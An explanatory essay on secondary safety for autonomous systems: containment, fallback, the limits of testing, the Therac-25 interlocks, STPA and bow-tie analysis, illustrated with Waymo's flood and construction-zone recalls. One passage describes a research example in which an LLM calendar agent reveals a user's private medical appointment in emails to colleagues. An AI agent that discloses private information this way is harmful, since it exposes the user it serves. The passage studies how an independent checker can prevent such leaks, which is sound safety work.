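# Secondary safety for autonomous systems: containment, fallback and accident mitigation

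## What secondary safety means for an autonomous system

Secondary safety is the part of safety engineering that limits harm once something has gone wrong. The term comes from road vehicles, where it refers to seat belts, airbags and bodywork that crumples. An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides and acts without a person directing each action. It needs more than these protections because there is no driver to notice when conditions become unusual. Engineers therefore have to limit in advance where the system can go, and give it a stable state to enter when it cannot carry on. Much the same is true of a driverless car, a delivery drone, a surgical robot or a software agent with access to a company's files.

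### A robotaxi in a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. Waymo said in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that the car's software detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed the car and kept going. The flood swept the car into a creek, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reported no injuries.

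The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to bar its cars from more of the places and conditions in which they might encounter a flooded high-speed road. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall all 3,791 vehicles with the software. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, Waymo was still developing the final remedy, which would improve how the cars respond to water.

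Despite the restrictions, another empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road during a storm on 20 May, and the company halted service in five cities, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo told the local newspaper, AJC (2026), that flooding in Atlanta that month came before the flash flood advisory. Any limit that depends on an official warning can't take effect until the warning is issued, even if roads have already flooded.

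In November, a Waymo in San Francisco stopped for water spouting from manholes on Oak Street. It blocked one of the few passable lanes and made the traffic jam worse, according to Barmann's *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (2026). Waymo suspended its Bay Area service the same day, CBS News reported in *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). Stopping is the obvious response to a flood, but it can also cause problems, depending on where the car stops.

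### Hazard, harm and risk

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for drafters of international safety standards, defines the basic terms. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, so the San Antonio flood did harm even though the car was empty. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Deep water moving across a road is a hazard even if no car ever arrives. A hazardous event is an event that can cause harm, in this case the car entering the water.

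Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Engineers usually multiply the two: frequency times severity, added up over the different kinds of accident. *Definitions and Terminology* traces this idea of risk, as the expected value of harm, to a paper that the mathematician Abraham de Moivre published in 1711. It helps to split the frequency in two:

risk = (hazardous events per year) × (chance that an event leads to harm) × (average severity of that harm)

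Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet drives into impassable water four times a year, and that one entry in four causes damage, at an average cost of $200,000. The risk is 4 × 0.25 × $200,000, or $200,000 a year. Software that recognises and avoids deep water reduces the number of entries. A lower speed on entry, or a door that still opens by hand, reduces the chance of damage or its average cost. Halving any of these three factors halves the risk, so on this arithmetic there is no reason to spend the whole budget on preventing entries.

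A weakness of multiplying probability by severity is that a thousand dented bumpers can equal one death. ISO/IEC defines risk more loosely, as a "combination" of the two, which leaves room to give rare disasters extra weight. The guide also treats safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe system still carries some risk. The risk that remains after all the safeguards is called residual risk.

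### The operating domain, and two ways of leaving it

Designers build an autonomous system for an operating domain (called the operational design domain in road rules), which is a set of conditions such as particular places, weather and speeds. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, treat the domain as a set of assumptions that the designers must write down. It is difficult to decide how much detail to include. Their example is an office robot whose domain includes "walls". Some sensors, such as lidar (which measures distance with laser light), cannot detect a translucent wall, so the domain has to specify the material too. But listing every attribute of everything creates too many combinations to analyse.

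Older autonomous systems largely avoided this problem because their owners controlled the surroundings. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, give the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, where barriers keep people off the track and signals govern every train. Nobody has that control on an open street, and they call it unrealistic to assume that a system will always stay inside its domain.

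An abnormal condition is any fault, event or environment that falls outside the design's assumptions. It can arise even when the system stays within its mapped operating area. The San Antonio road was open to Waymo's cars until the day of the accident, and the company excluded such roads in such weather only afterwards. The *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety* (2023) make the same point about robotaxis that stopped on streetcar tracks, which did not behave as expected even though they were within their domain.

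It matters whether a danger comes from a fault or from a wrong design assumption. A fault is a defect that makes a part depart from its specification, such as a cracked sensor or a corrupted memory chip. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) follows ISO usage, in which a failure occurs when a fault ends an intended behaviour. When a design assumption is wrong, every part can work as specified and the outcome can still be dangerous, because the specification doesn't match real conditions. Car engineers treat this problem as a separate discipline, called safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

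The San Antonio accident looks like the result of a wrong assumption. McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as a loop of four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. By Waymo's account, the first two worked well enough to detect water that might be impassable. The vehicle then wrongly decided to slow down instead of stopping. In its filing, Waymo mentions no broken part and puts the share of recalled vehicles with the defect at 100 per cent. This fits a wrong assumption, but a programming error would also be present in every car, and the filing gives no cause. Either way, a self-test for failed hardware would probably have found nothing. Safeguards that depend on a fault signal miss this kind of accident, so a secondary safeguard should work whatever the cause.

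### Primary and secondary safety

ISO's *Road vehicles — Traffic accident analysis* (2020), a vocabulary standard that ISO confirmed as current in 2025, defines primary safety as the systems and features that prevent accidents or make them rarer, such as electronic stability control. Secondary safety covers the features that reduce injury in an accident, such as restraints and windscreens that resist penetration. Many engineers call these "active" and "passive" safety.

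From here on, "secondary safety" has a wider sense. Primary safety means preventing accidents by making the system do its task correctly. A secondary safeguard is any measure that limits harm once correct functioning has failed or can no longer be relied on. The line has moved from the moment of impact back to the moment when the system stops being trustworthy, and two groups of measures cross over with it. One is containment: limits, set in advance, on where a system can go, how much energy it carries and what it is able to change. The other is fallback, which means bringing the system to a stable condition when it cannot continue. (Road rules have their own legal terms for that condition.)

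Someone judging a driverless car needs to know which protections would still work if the driving software made an error. The older division between primary and secondary safety doesn't show this, because it puts the driving software and the emergency stop under one heading. A road engineer could fairly object to the wider sense of secondary safety, since ISO's vocabulary counts pulling over in time to avoid a crash as primary safety. *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* (2017) offers a partial precedent for the wider sense. It sorts countermeasures partly by what they respond to, and its "protection" class holds mechanisms that do not depend on any particular failure, whether they prevent risk or only lessen the harm. Accident statistics in the road engineers' categories do not map neatly onto the wider sense.

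Waymo's response to the flood was containment in this sense. The company could not fix the cars' decision-making in a day, so it changed where and when they drove. It did the same in June 2026, when NHTSA published a recall over cars that might enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until new software was ready.

### Before, during and after

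People had to be persuaded that preventing crashes is not enough. Hugh De Haven survived a serious crash as a pilot in the First World War and wondered why men had died in milder ones. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls of up to 150 feet. Later researchers confirmed his conclusion that the human body can survive very large impacts if something spreads and cushions the force. William Haddon, the physician who first headed the federal agency that became NHTSA, told this history in the late 1960s in *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*.

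Haddon argued that crashes were common enough to be worth designing for, while his opponents held that they were too rare. By his count, at least one car in five would, over its lifetime, be in a crash in which its interior injured someone, and about one in thirty would hit a pedestrian hard enough to injure or kill. He also had preliminary evidence that energy-absorbing steering columns reduced drivers' injuries and deaths by 70 to 80 per cent.

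Haddon divided the problem into three phases. The pre-crash phase covers everything that makes a crash more likely, such as drink or a burst tyre. In the crash phase, the design of the car and the roadside determines whether and how badly people are hurt. After the crash, survival depends on things like an intact fuel tank and an ambulance crew trained in first aid. For an autonomous system, the first phase needs to be split, because some safeguards always operate and others act only when a problem arises.

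| Phase | Type of safeguard | In a flood |
|---|---|---|
| Before, in normal running | Containment | Keep cars off low-lying roads in heavy rain |
| Before, once something is wrong | A runtime monitor (a component that checks the system as it operates); a simpler backup controller; a fallback state; handover to a person | Stop short of the water, out of the way of other traffic |
| During | Lower impact speed, structures that absorb energy, restraints, a drone's parachute | Enter the water slowly |
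| After | Staying put, cutting off the battery, calling for help, giving rescuers access | Doors that open without power; an automatic call giving the car's position |

Haddon later crossed the phases with the factors that contribute to an injury, producing a grid that is now named after him. *A life course approach to injury prevention* fills in the grid for car crashes, with columns for the person, the vehicle and the environment. In the phase before the crash, good brakes go under the vehicle and speed limits go under the environment. As the environment column shows, a safeguard need not be part of the machine. For example, a gate across a road that floods protects every car, including those whose software is wrong.

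Public health uses these words slightly differently. *A Systematic Analytic Approach to Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Planning* notes that the three phases match primary, secondary and tertiary prevention. A doctor would therefore call the ambulance tertiary, but here it counts as secondary.

### Functional safety and inherent safety

Two related terms, functional safety and inherent safety, describe how a protection works. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective functions operating correctly. For example, a sensor has to detect a hazard, a processor has to select a response and a brake has to engage. Engineers grade how dependable each function must be. The grades in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety functions, are called safety integrity levels. Inherent safety removes the hazard or reduces it at the source, so nothing has to work at the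 critical moment.

Functional safety and inherently safe design can each be part of either primary or secondary safety. An airbag is a secondary safeguard that depends on functional safety, because it is useless if its sensor misses the crash. A crumple zone is also secondary, but it works by bending and has no active function that could fail. ISO/IEC rank inherently safe design first for roughly this reason. Measures inherent in a product tend to keep working, whereas even good guards and protective devices can fail, and people can defeat them.

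Containment can be either inherent or a protective function. A drone too light to injure anyone is inherently safe in that respect, while a drone that software keeps inside a virtual fence is safe only as long as the software and the positioning signal are right. Waymo's flood restrictions are in practice a protective function that can fail, because they need timely weather information and correct maps. They can look inherent at first because ISO/IEC's definition includes changes to a product's "operating characteristics".

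Inherently safe design and traditional protective devices do not transfer easily to autonomous systems, according to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022). Inherently safe design is reasonable only if it leaves the system enough freedom to be useful. Traditional protective devices are simple and take little account of the situation. The tables in functional safety standards like IEC 61508, which match development methods to integrity levels, do not cover AI, so an engineer cannot look up which methods a learned component would need to reach a given level.

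### A borderline case: automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision. Whether it prevents the crash or only makes it less severe depends on the distance to the obstacle. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If the obstacle is at a shorter distance d, the car hits it at a speed of √(v² − 2ad).

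A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 8 metres per second squared stops in about 12 metres, ignoring the delay before the brakes take effect. With the same equipment and braking force, it avoids a crash if it has 13 metres to stop, but crashes at about 25 km/h if it has only 9. Because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, the car in the second case hits with about a quarter of the energy it had before braking.

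ISO lists the system as an example of primary safety. The European crash-test body Euro NCAP (2025) based its 2026 ratings on Haddon's phases and divided them into four stages: safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. It puts emergency braking under crash avoidance, but says that stage covers systems that "prevent or mitigate critical incidents".

In the wider sense of secondary safety, whether braking is primary or secondary depends on what it relies on. When a driverless car's main software detects a pedestrian and brakes, that is ordinary driving, and so primary safety. If a separate unit with its own sensors brakes because the main software has not, the unit is a secondary safeguard, even if the car stops in time to avoid an accident.

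## Why hazard lists and testing leave a remainder

The usual way to make a machine safe is to list what could go wrong, design against each item and test the result. The case for secondary safeguards is that some risk is left over even when engineers do all of this well. It has five premises:

1. Nobody can list every condition that an open environment will produce.
2. A system can meet its specification and still do harm in a situation that the specification doesn't mention.
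3. Testing before release cannot show that the remaining risk is small enough.
4. Some measures limit harm whatever caused it.
5. Those measures are worth what they cost.

If all five conditions hold, even a developer with excellent primary safety should provide secondary safeguards. Whether those safeguards are worth their cost will vary from one machine to another, partly because they sometimes cause harm themselves.

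### Why the list is never complete

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use the term "open context" for surroundings that nobody can describe fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. Streets and building sites are both open contexts. Designers overlook some of the conditions that arise there and have no way of knowing about others. The surroundings also change after the design is finished. When electric scooters appeared on pavements, every earlier list of road users became incomplete. More thorough analysis at the start would reduce the oversights, but it does little about things that don't exist yet.

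Car engineers have a standard, ISO 21448, for dangers that arise without any fault in the vehicle. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, summarise its scheme, which sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Situations the car handles well | Problems that engineers have found and must fix or avoid |
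| **Unknown** | Harmless surprises | Dangers that nobody has found yet |

The aim is to reduce risk across the right-hand column. Engineers deal with known hazards by changing the design or narrowing the operating domain. They look for unknown ones through analysis and testing, and each discovery moves a scenario up a row. It is hard to know when to stop searching, because a list of known hazards doesn't show how many are still unknown.

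Knowing about a hazard doesn't guarantee a working remedy. Waymo's June 2026 recall over freeway construction zones followed incidents in which cars drove past ramp closures (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Waymo made corrections and gradually brought back freeway rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Six days later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Construction zones had been a listed hazard for months, so the remainder includes listed hazards whose fix doesn't work everywhere, as well as hazards that nobody listed.

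### Many rare events

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that the success of finding and fixing problems depends on the distribution of rare events. Driving until something goes wrong, fixing it and driving on works well if there are only a few kinds of surprise, but fails if there are a great many kinds and each is extremely rare.

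Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and that its developer test-drives for 500 million miles and fixes every problem it finds.

- **100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles.** The fleet meets each kind five times on average, and the chance of missing any particular kind is e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent. After the fixes, surprises come about once in 150 million miles.
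- **100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 billion miles.** The fleet meets about 500 surprises, nearly all of different kinds. Fixing every one of them removes 0.5 per cent of the problem, and the fleet still meets a surprise about once every million miles.

Statisticians call the second pattern a heavy tail. A developer can get some idea of which pattern it faces from its own log, using a rule that Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised during their wartime codebreaking and Good published in 1953. The Good-Turing rule estimates the chance that the next event will be of a kind never seen before:

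chance of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) ÷ (total number of events)

The share of one-offs in the log estimates the share of future events that will be new. If a kind of event appears only once in the log, that event would have been new to someone who had seen all the others, and the next event is in much the same position. If 40 of 10,000 logged unusual events are one-offs, about 0.4 per cent of future unusual events will be new, so a fleet that logs 10,000 a month should expect about 40 of a new kind next month. In the invented example, about 3 of the 500 logged surprises would be one-offs in the first case and about 498 in the second, so the number of one-offs would distinguish the two cases.

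The estimate assumes that future events come from the same mix as past ones, which fails when a service opens in a new city or has its first winter. It also depends on how finely analysts sort events. If "flooded road" is one kind, it will soon have many entries, but if analysts split it by depth, current and time of day, many of those entries become one-offs. Finally, it estimates the share of events that belong in the "unknown" row of the table, but does not separate harmless surprises from deadly ones.

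### Where the specification is silent

Suppose engineers specify how a mobile robot in an open work yard should swerve around each type of moving object they can think of, but they don't think of cyclists, who also use the yard. The robot may then perform its specified manoeuvre perfectly and still hit someone. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* uses a yard like this as its example.

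Rueß and Burton call the difference between what people intend and what they specify a "semantic gap". The gap widens when the system or its surroundings are complicated, and when the system takes over decisions that used to rest on a person's intuition or ethical judgement. An employer doesn't have to tell a van driver to stay out of a river, because the driver already knows to, but somebody has to supply that knowledge to an autonomous system.

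Mathematical proof can establish that a program meets its specification for every possible input, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which may not match the real world. Bridge builders face the same mismatch and add a safety margin by designing the bridge to carry more than the expected load. Software has no clear equivalent of load, so there is no obvious place to add a margin. For an autonomous system, the closest equivalent to a safety margin is perhaps a speed cap or a fence.

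### How much testing it would take

If designers can't identify every hazard by reasoning, they would need a great deal of testing to show that the ones they missed matter little when the harm is rare and severe.

Let r be the chance of a fatal event in any one mile, and assume that miles are independent of one another. The chance of driving n miles with no fatal event is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. After n clean miles, the 95 per cent upper bound on r is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

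e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 2.996/n, or about 3/n

In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n ≈ 275 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. This assumes that no one dies during the test. If one death occurs, the 3 becomes 4.7 and the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

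They did the same for injuries and crashes, and for stronger claims:

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, given no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What the rate is, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20 per cent lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

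(All the figures use 95 per cent confidence. Those in the bottom row also give the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement.) A developer can plausibly gather evidence on ordinary crashes before launch, but not on deaths. The evidence also applies, strictly, only to the software version that drove the miles, so a major update puts some of it in doubt.

Aircraft engineers had met this problem much earlier, with stricter targets. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for the first failure is about 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000, and Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

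They also checked whether fixing bugs along the way and extrapolating the improvement would help. Using data from an earlier experiment, they fitted a trend to a program's falling failure rate as programmers removed its bugs. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs were fixed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe. If an observer with no prior opinion watches a system run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand, but only about a one in a thousand chance of another million. An observer who concludes after a thousand hours of testing that the typical time to failure is a million hours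 must have more or less believed it beforehand.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 contribution to a system-safety mailing list, criticises Kalra and Paddock's approach for treating testing as if it began from ignorance. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so test miles should count for what they add to the confidence that those precautions already justify. This criticism is fair, and it means that 275 million miles is not a minimum for every safety argument. But the earlier confidence needs support of its own, and *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) describes the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents as "so often wrong".

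Simulation is the other obvious reply, since computers can now run far more test cases than any fleet could drive. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. That still leaves doubt about the test equipment, including the "oracle", which judges whether each result is correct. Open environments add a further difficulty, because a simulator contains only the kinds of thing its builders put in. It can run millions of combinations of rain, traffic and glare, but none of them will include a scooter unless someone has modelled one.

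They also said that readers had been wrong to take fixed numerical limits from their first paper. How much reliability a developer can show depends on the system. A nuclear protection system may consist of a few lines of code, while air traffic control runs on an enormous network of interacting programs. Reliability is therefore much easier to show statistically for simple components, which is a reason to make safeguards simple.

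### Protection that works whatever the cause

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), is a well-known example of what can happen when designers remove such protection. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the history in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The machine could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a beam with about a hundred times the current at a metal target. If the strong beam came on when the target was not in place, it hit the patient directly.

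An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware interlocks, circuits that physically prevent the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration. AECL left most of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25 machines gave massive overdoses to six people, several of whom died.

At least two separate bugs were to blame. In Tyler, Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, and the software missed the correction. In Yakima, Washington, a counter rolled over to zero on every 256th pass through a routine, which made the software skip a check on the position of the equipment. Fixing the Tyler bug would not have protected the patient in Yakima, but a circuit that cut off the strong beam whenever the target was missing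 would have protected patients at both sites.

The older Therac-20 allows a nearly controlled comparison. After the accidents, a physicist at the University of Chicago discovered that it had the same editing bug. Students there had been triggering the bug for some time with unusual entries, but this only blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers.

In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL estimated the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion. It left out remaining programming errors because it assumed testing had already reduced them. A hardware interlock would have made that assumption much less important. AECL eventually added an independent hardware shutdown, among other corrections.

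The interlock works whatever the cause, but only against a harm that somebody has identified, in this case a strong beam with no target in place. Designers who use such protection still need to list the ways people could be hurt, but that list is much shorter than a list of everything that could lead to those harms.

A second copy of the main system would not have the same effect. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) explains why for cars. If nobody can show that the driving software is safe, the same is true of its duplicate. The same cause may also disable both copies. A developer who builds two different versions to avoid this has to decide which one to trust when they disagree. The paper recommends a simpler supervisor with fewer abilities, whose behaviour engineers can predict.

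Physical limits work even when the machine fails to recognise a person. A weaker motor, for example, limits how hard a moving part can hit someone. ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, puts such inherently safe design ahead of protective devices and warnings. At the strictest safety integrity level, a protective function may fail between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* put the error rate of learned classifiers in 2022 at between one in ten and one in a thousand for common tasks. A car's cameras capture a pedestrian in many frames, so an error on one image isn't equivalent to a failed demand, but the gap between the rates is wide enough that a designer shouldn't make every protection depend on such a classifier.

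### Objection: driverless cars already crash less than people

The strongest evidence against the need for more safeguards comes from Waymo, whose fleet has also supplied many of the examples. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Compared with average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, they were in 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death (about three crashes instead of about 58).

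Chance can't explain a difference of that size. Three observed crashes are hard to reconcile with a true average above about nine, and even nine would be about 85 per cent below the human figure. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault and adjusts for where in each city the cars drive. Advocates of secondary safeguards should accept that these cars are much safer than the average driver on the streets they use.

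However, the crash record reflects the whole system, including its secondary safeguards. Waymo restricts where and when its cars drive, and Törngren and colleagues noted that the safety reports of General Motors and Waymo described duplicated critical subsystems and independent collision avoidance. A low crash rate with these measures in place doesn't show what the rate would be without them, just as a low death rate in cars with seat belts doesn't justify removing the belts.

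The record also came after release, so it could not have helped anyone decide whether to let the first driverless car onto the road, and it is weak evidence about a different company's software. Even for Waymo it has gaps, because Waymo leaves freeways out of the human benchmark and none of the five cities gets much snow. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software and vehicles keep changing, so today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles. California's regulators called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" while these favourable figures were current. Waymo said that the incidents behind the decision caused no collisions or injuries. The two positions are compatible, because an average over city streets contains almost no information about closed freeway lanes.

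Waymo's 271 million miles are still slightly too few to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher than the 2013 national rate. That would take 275 million miles without a death. At the national rate, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths. Waymo's headline figures also group deaths with serious injuries.

The objection holds for a mature fleet on familiar streets, where the remaining risk is low and an expensive new safeguard would prevent little harm. It is much weaker for a new developer, a new city or a new type of road.

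### Objection: the money would do more good in prevention

Spending money on making crashes less severe is sometimes wasteful while the driving software still has known faults, because a prevented crash injures nobody. When a hazard is common and cheap to fix, fixing it should come first.

Preventing failures gets more expensive as a system improves, because the frequent faults show up early and the rare ones remain. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures from the testing of a command and control system, the average time between failures improved by a factor of 3.6 between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. Since risk is the product of frequency and severity, additional money should go wherever it reduces that product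 most, and after years of work on the driving software, that may well be something other than the software.

Secondary safeguards are also easier to test. An engineer can test an airbag by crashing a car in a laboratory instead of waiting for a rare event on the road. Suppose a car drives 3 million miles without a dangerous failure of its main software, and a separate safeguard passes 300 staged emergencies in a row. The 3/n rule then puts the software's rate of dangerous failures below one in a million miles and the safeguard's failure rate below 1 per cent. If the two fail independently, the combined rate is below one in 100 million miles, which is slightly better than the human death rate. A direct test would need about 100 times as much driving to show this.

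The weak point is the assumption that the two systems fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which different teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so a situation that defeats one program is more likely to defeat another. Heavy rain, for example, can blind both the main system and its backup. The calculation is therefore only as good as the separation between the two systems, which is a reason to prefer a safeguard that works on a different principle, such as a speed cap, over a second program that looks at the same scene.

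Prevention also can't address every cause of a crash. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Better driving software in one vehicle does little to prevent other drivers' mistakes, but the vehicle's designers can still influence how badly an impact hurts someone.

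The stronger form of the cost objection is about lost usefulness more than money. A robot arm that always moves slowly is safer but gets less done. A taxi service that closes whenever it rains protects passengers from crashes in its taxis, but they have to travel some other way. Limiting the arm's speed only when a person is nearby would recover most of the lost work, but safety would again depend on a sensor detecting the person.

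## Choosing safeguards by working back from the harm

A hardware interlock would have protected patients from both of the Therac-25's bugs. To design one, an engineer had to know how the machine could hurt a patient, but not which fault would make it do so. Designers can apply the same reasoning to a whole autonomous system, in three steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, such as a death, an injury or a leak of private records.
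2. Work out what the system could do to bring about each loss, for whatever reason.
3. Put a barrier on each path from the system to the loss.

The second step is manageable because a system can do harm only through four things: energy, reach (the places and people it can get to), permissions (the things it can change by sending a command) and dependants (the people who suffer if it stops working). An invented example is a robot that carries medicine around a hospital.

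| What the robot has | How it could cause a loss | A possible barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Energy: 80 kg moving along a corridor | It knocks a patient over | Gearing that cannot exceed walking pace |
| Reach: every floor the lift serves | It carries an infection out of an isolation ward | A lift that will not take it to that floor |
| Permissions: it can unlock its own drawer | It gives drugs to the wrong person | A lock that also needs a nurse's badge |
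| Dependants: wards waiting for medicine | It stops, and a patient misses a dose | A small stock of medicine on each ward |

The gearing protects patients from a robot with a blinded sensor, a wrong map or an intruder in its software, even if the designer anticipated none of these. Harm to people who depend on the robot is easy to overlook because the robot causes it by doing nothing. An emergency stop would protect people in the corridor but make missed doses more likely.

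### Tracing the paths with STPA

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, developed a formal version of this procedure called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The *STPA Handbook* (2018), which she wrote with John Thomas, describes the steps. Analysts first agree with everyone who has a stake in the system on the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller (a person or a program) sends commands and receives feedback. Next, they identify when each command would be dangerous. Finally, they look for reasons the controller might give a dangerous command or a safe command might have no effect.

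STPA defines "hazard" more narrowly than ISO/IEC do, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. At a nuclear power station, a release of radioactive material is a hazard even if the wind blows it out to sea. The wind is not a hazard, because the engineers can't control it. "Brake failure" is not a hazard either, because it is a cause, and the handbook warns that naming causes this early makes it easy to miss less obvious ones. If the list has more than about seven to ten hazards, the analysts should consider merging some of them.

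There are also only a few questions to ask about each command. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four types of control error from Leveson's work. The hospital robot's "move" command could go wrong in all four ways: the robot moves when someone is in its path, fails to move away from a fire exit, enters the lift too early, or keeps going after it should have stopped.

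In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt the method to a software agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send emails. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues. This happens even though every tool works as intended and nobody has attacked the system.

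To anticipate this, they ask what each person values and turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss, and the other people at the meeting value prompt notice, so a late email is a loss. They derive two rules from these losses: no email may contain information that is private to someone other than its recipient, and every attendee must get an email immediately after any change to an event. A separate program would check each command before it ran, so enforcing the rules wouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

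Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a mathematical model of the agent. When the model didn't include the rules, an automatic checker quickly found sequences of commands that leaked private data. Once the rules were added, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and tell people. The checker only covered sequences up to a fixed length, and the guarantee fails if someone labels private data as public. Doshi and colleagues accept that the rules make the agent less useful. They also limit the approach to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to write precise safety requirements for an agent that can do anything.

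### Placing barriers on a bow-tie diagram

STPA is good at finding dangerous behaviour, but its output doesn't show at a glance which paths still lack a barrier, so engineers often use a bow-tie diagram for that. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) describes a diagram with an unwanted "top event" in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right. Barriers on the left-hand paths help prevent the event, and those on the right-hand paths limit the damage.

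For the San Antonio flood, the top event could be "car in deep moving water". The causes on the left are sudden rain, a map that doesn't mark a low-lying road and a software error in assessing the water. Waymo's weather restrictions belong on this side. The consequences on the right are a trapped passenger and a car that drifts into a creek, and the barriers there include a low entry speed, doors that open without power and an automatic call for help.

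The diagram also includes "escalation factors", conditions that weaken a barrier. For example, a storm that floods the road may also knock out the mobile network, so the automatic call fails when someone needs it.

A bow-tie draws each accident as a line from cause to consequence. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that STPA also covers interactions between components. The calendar leak came from such an interaction, and an engineer who started from a list of broken parts would probably miss it. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other industries, finds that bow-ties are simple and quick but prone to oversimplification, and that they often make existing knowledge explicit without producing new knowledge. These limits are a good reason to use STPA to find the paths to harm and a bow-tie to check the barriers.

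### Where the analysis still depends on imagination

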